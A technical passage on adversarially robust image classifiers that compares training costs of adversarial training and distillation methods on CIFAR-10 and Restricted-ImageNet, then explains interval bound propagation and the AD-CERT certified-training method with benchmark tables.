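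Vaishnavi and colleagues timed complete training runs for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Their fast version of adversarial training uses lower-precision arithmetic where possible and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Free adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Representation matching trains the student to match the teacher's penultimate-layer activations on clean images, and in these runs it used a ResNet-18 teacher.

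| Training | Epochs | Total minutes | Clean | AutoPGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 150 | 1,808 | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| Fast adversarial training | 40 | 193 | 83.73% | 50.47% |
| Free adversarial training | 96 | 58 | 77.74% | 45.20% |
| Free adversarial training | 48 | 29 | 71.28% | 41.53% |
| Representation matching | 48 | 32 | 80.32% | 48.67% |

Representation matching is 57 times faster than standard adversarial training, but it also uses the arithmetic and learning rate of fast adversarial training. It is six times faster than fast adversarial training, but its student is 3.4 percentage points less accurate on clean images and 1.8 points less robust. With about half an hour of training, it does much better than free adversarial training on both clean accuracy and robustness.

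On the larger images of Restricted-ImageNet, representation matching trained a ResNet-50 in 13.7 hours, compared with 253.7 hours for standard adversarial training. Each epoch was about seven times faster, and training needed 60 epochs instead of 150. However, this student had an AlexNet teacher and was 16 points less robust.

### When to count the teacher's training

The times for representation matching also exclude the teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues report that with the teacher included, their method is on average 17.5 times faster than standard adversarial training and 2.7 times faster than the fast version. These ratios are inconsistent. Standard adversarial training took 9.4 times as long as the fast version, so a method 17.5 times faster than standard would be only 1.9 times faster than the fast version. With either ratio, the teacher and student together take roughly 70 to 100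 minutes to train, well below the fast version's 193 minutes.

Someone who has to train the teacher can spread its cost over several students. If the teacher costs $C_T$, each distilled student $C_S$ and each adversarially trained network $C_A$, distillation saves time once the number of students $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{C_T}{C_A - C_S}$$

With representation matching, the small teacher takes less time to train than a single student saves. With IGAM, if the teacher is as large as the student and all networks train for the same number of epochs, it takes $815/(815-347) \approx 1.7$ students to save as much time as the teacher takes to train, so two students are enough. If a public teacher is available, the user doesn't have to train one.

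A second teacher also makes each student take longer to train. On an H100 GPU, information bottleneck distillation took 260 minutes, and the versions with a clean teacher took about 1.5 times as long. These figures appear to exclude the time spent training the teachers.

### Robustness with a proof

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true value. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because it counts only the images for which a program called a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct prediction.

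Adversarially trained networks are very hard to verify. Certified training makes the task easier by including bounds on the network's output in the loss. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval of values it could take and computes an interval for every value in the network. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, an interval with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ becomes

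$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The intervals are valid but often too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal $x$, where $x$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and gives an interval from −0.4 to 0.4. Training against these intervals narrows them but lowers clean accuracy.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, adds an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. Its method, AD-CERT, minimises

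$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,D\left(S(x'),T(x)\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The first term uses the same target as ARD, the teacher's soft label for the clean image. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the cross-entropy computed from the worst logit differences that the intervals allow. The teacher adds only one forward pass per batch.

Soft labels may suit certified training because their loss is lowest at a finite margin between logits. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the ideal difference between the student's logits is $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$. With a true label, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

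The table compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP, which uses true labels instead of the teacher's, and CC-DIST, which matches a robust teacher's activations. The figures for MTL-IBP and CC-DIST come from earlier publications.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Target | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | true labels | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| | AD-CERT | soft labels | 79.21% | 65.08% |
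| | CC-DIST | activations | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | true labels | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| | AD-CERT | soft labels | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | CC-DIST | activations | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | true labels | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| | AD-CERT | soft labels | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | CC-DIST | activations | 43.78% | 27.88% |

Distillation somewhat eases the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Matching activations raises clean accuracy in all three settings, by up to eight points, and slightly raises certified accuracy. Soft labels give the highest certified accuracy of the three methods, but by less than a point, and at 8/255 they lower clean accuracy.

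The AD-CERT paper also compares the two distillation methods using the same teacher and code. The gap in certified accuracy at 2/255 was wider in this comparison, with 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-DIST. CC-DIST did much better in its own paper, and the AD-CERT paper acknowledges that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

A further test without the interval bounds allows a comparison of soft labels and activations on perturbed images under AutoAttack. At 2/255, students of the same teacher were almost equally robust with soft labels (73.62%) and activations (73.55%). At 8/255, soft labels gave 77.08% clean and 41.64% robust accuracy, and activations gave 78.95% and 37.49%. The activation-matching student also learned from true labels, which may have contributed to its higher clean accuracy and lower robustness.

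Certification still comes with a large loss of accuracy. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student has almost 20 points less clean accuracy than its teacher and 5.3 points less AutoAttack accuracy. However, its true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, whereas the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images it tried. SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change with the input, does better in this setting without any teacher, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.
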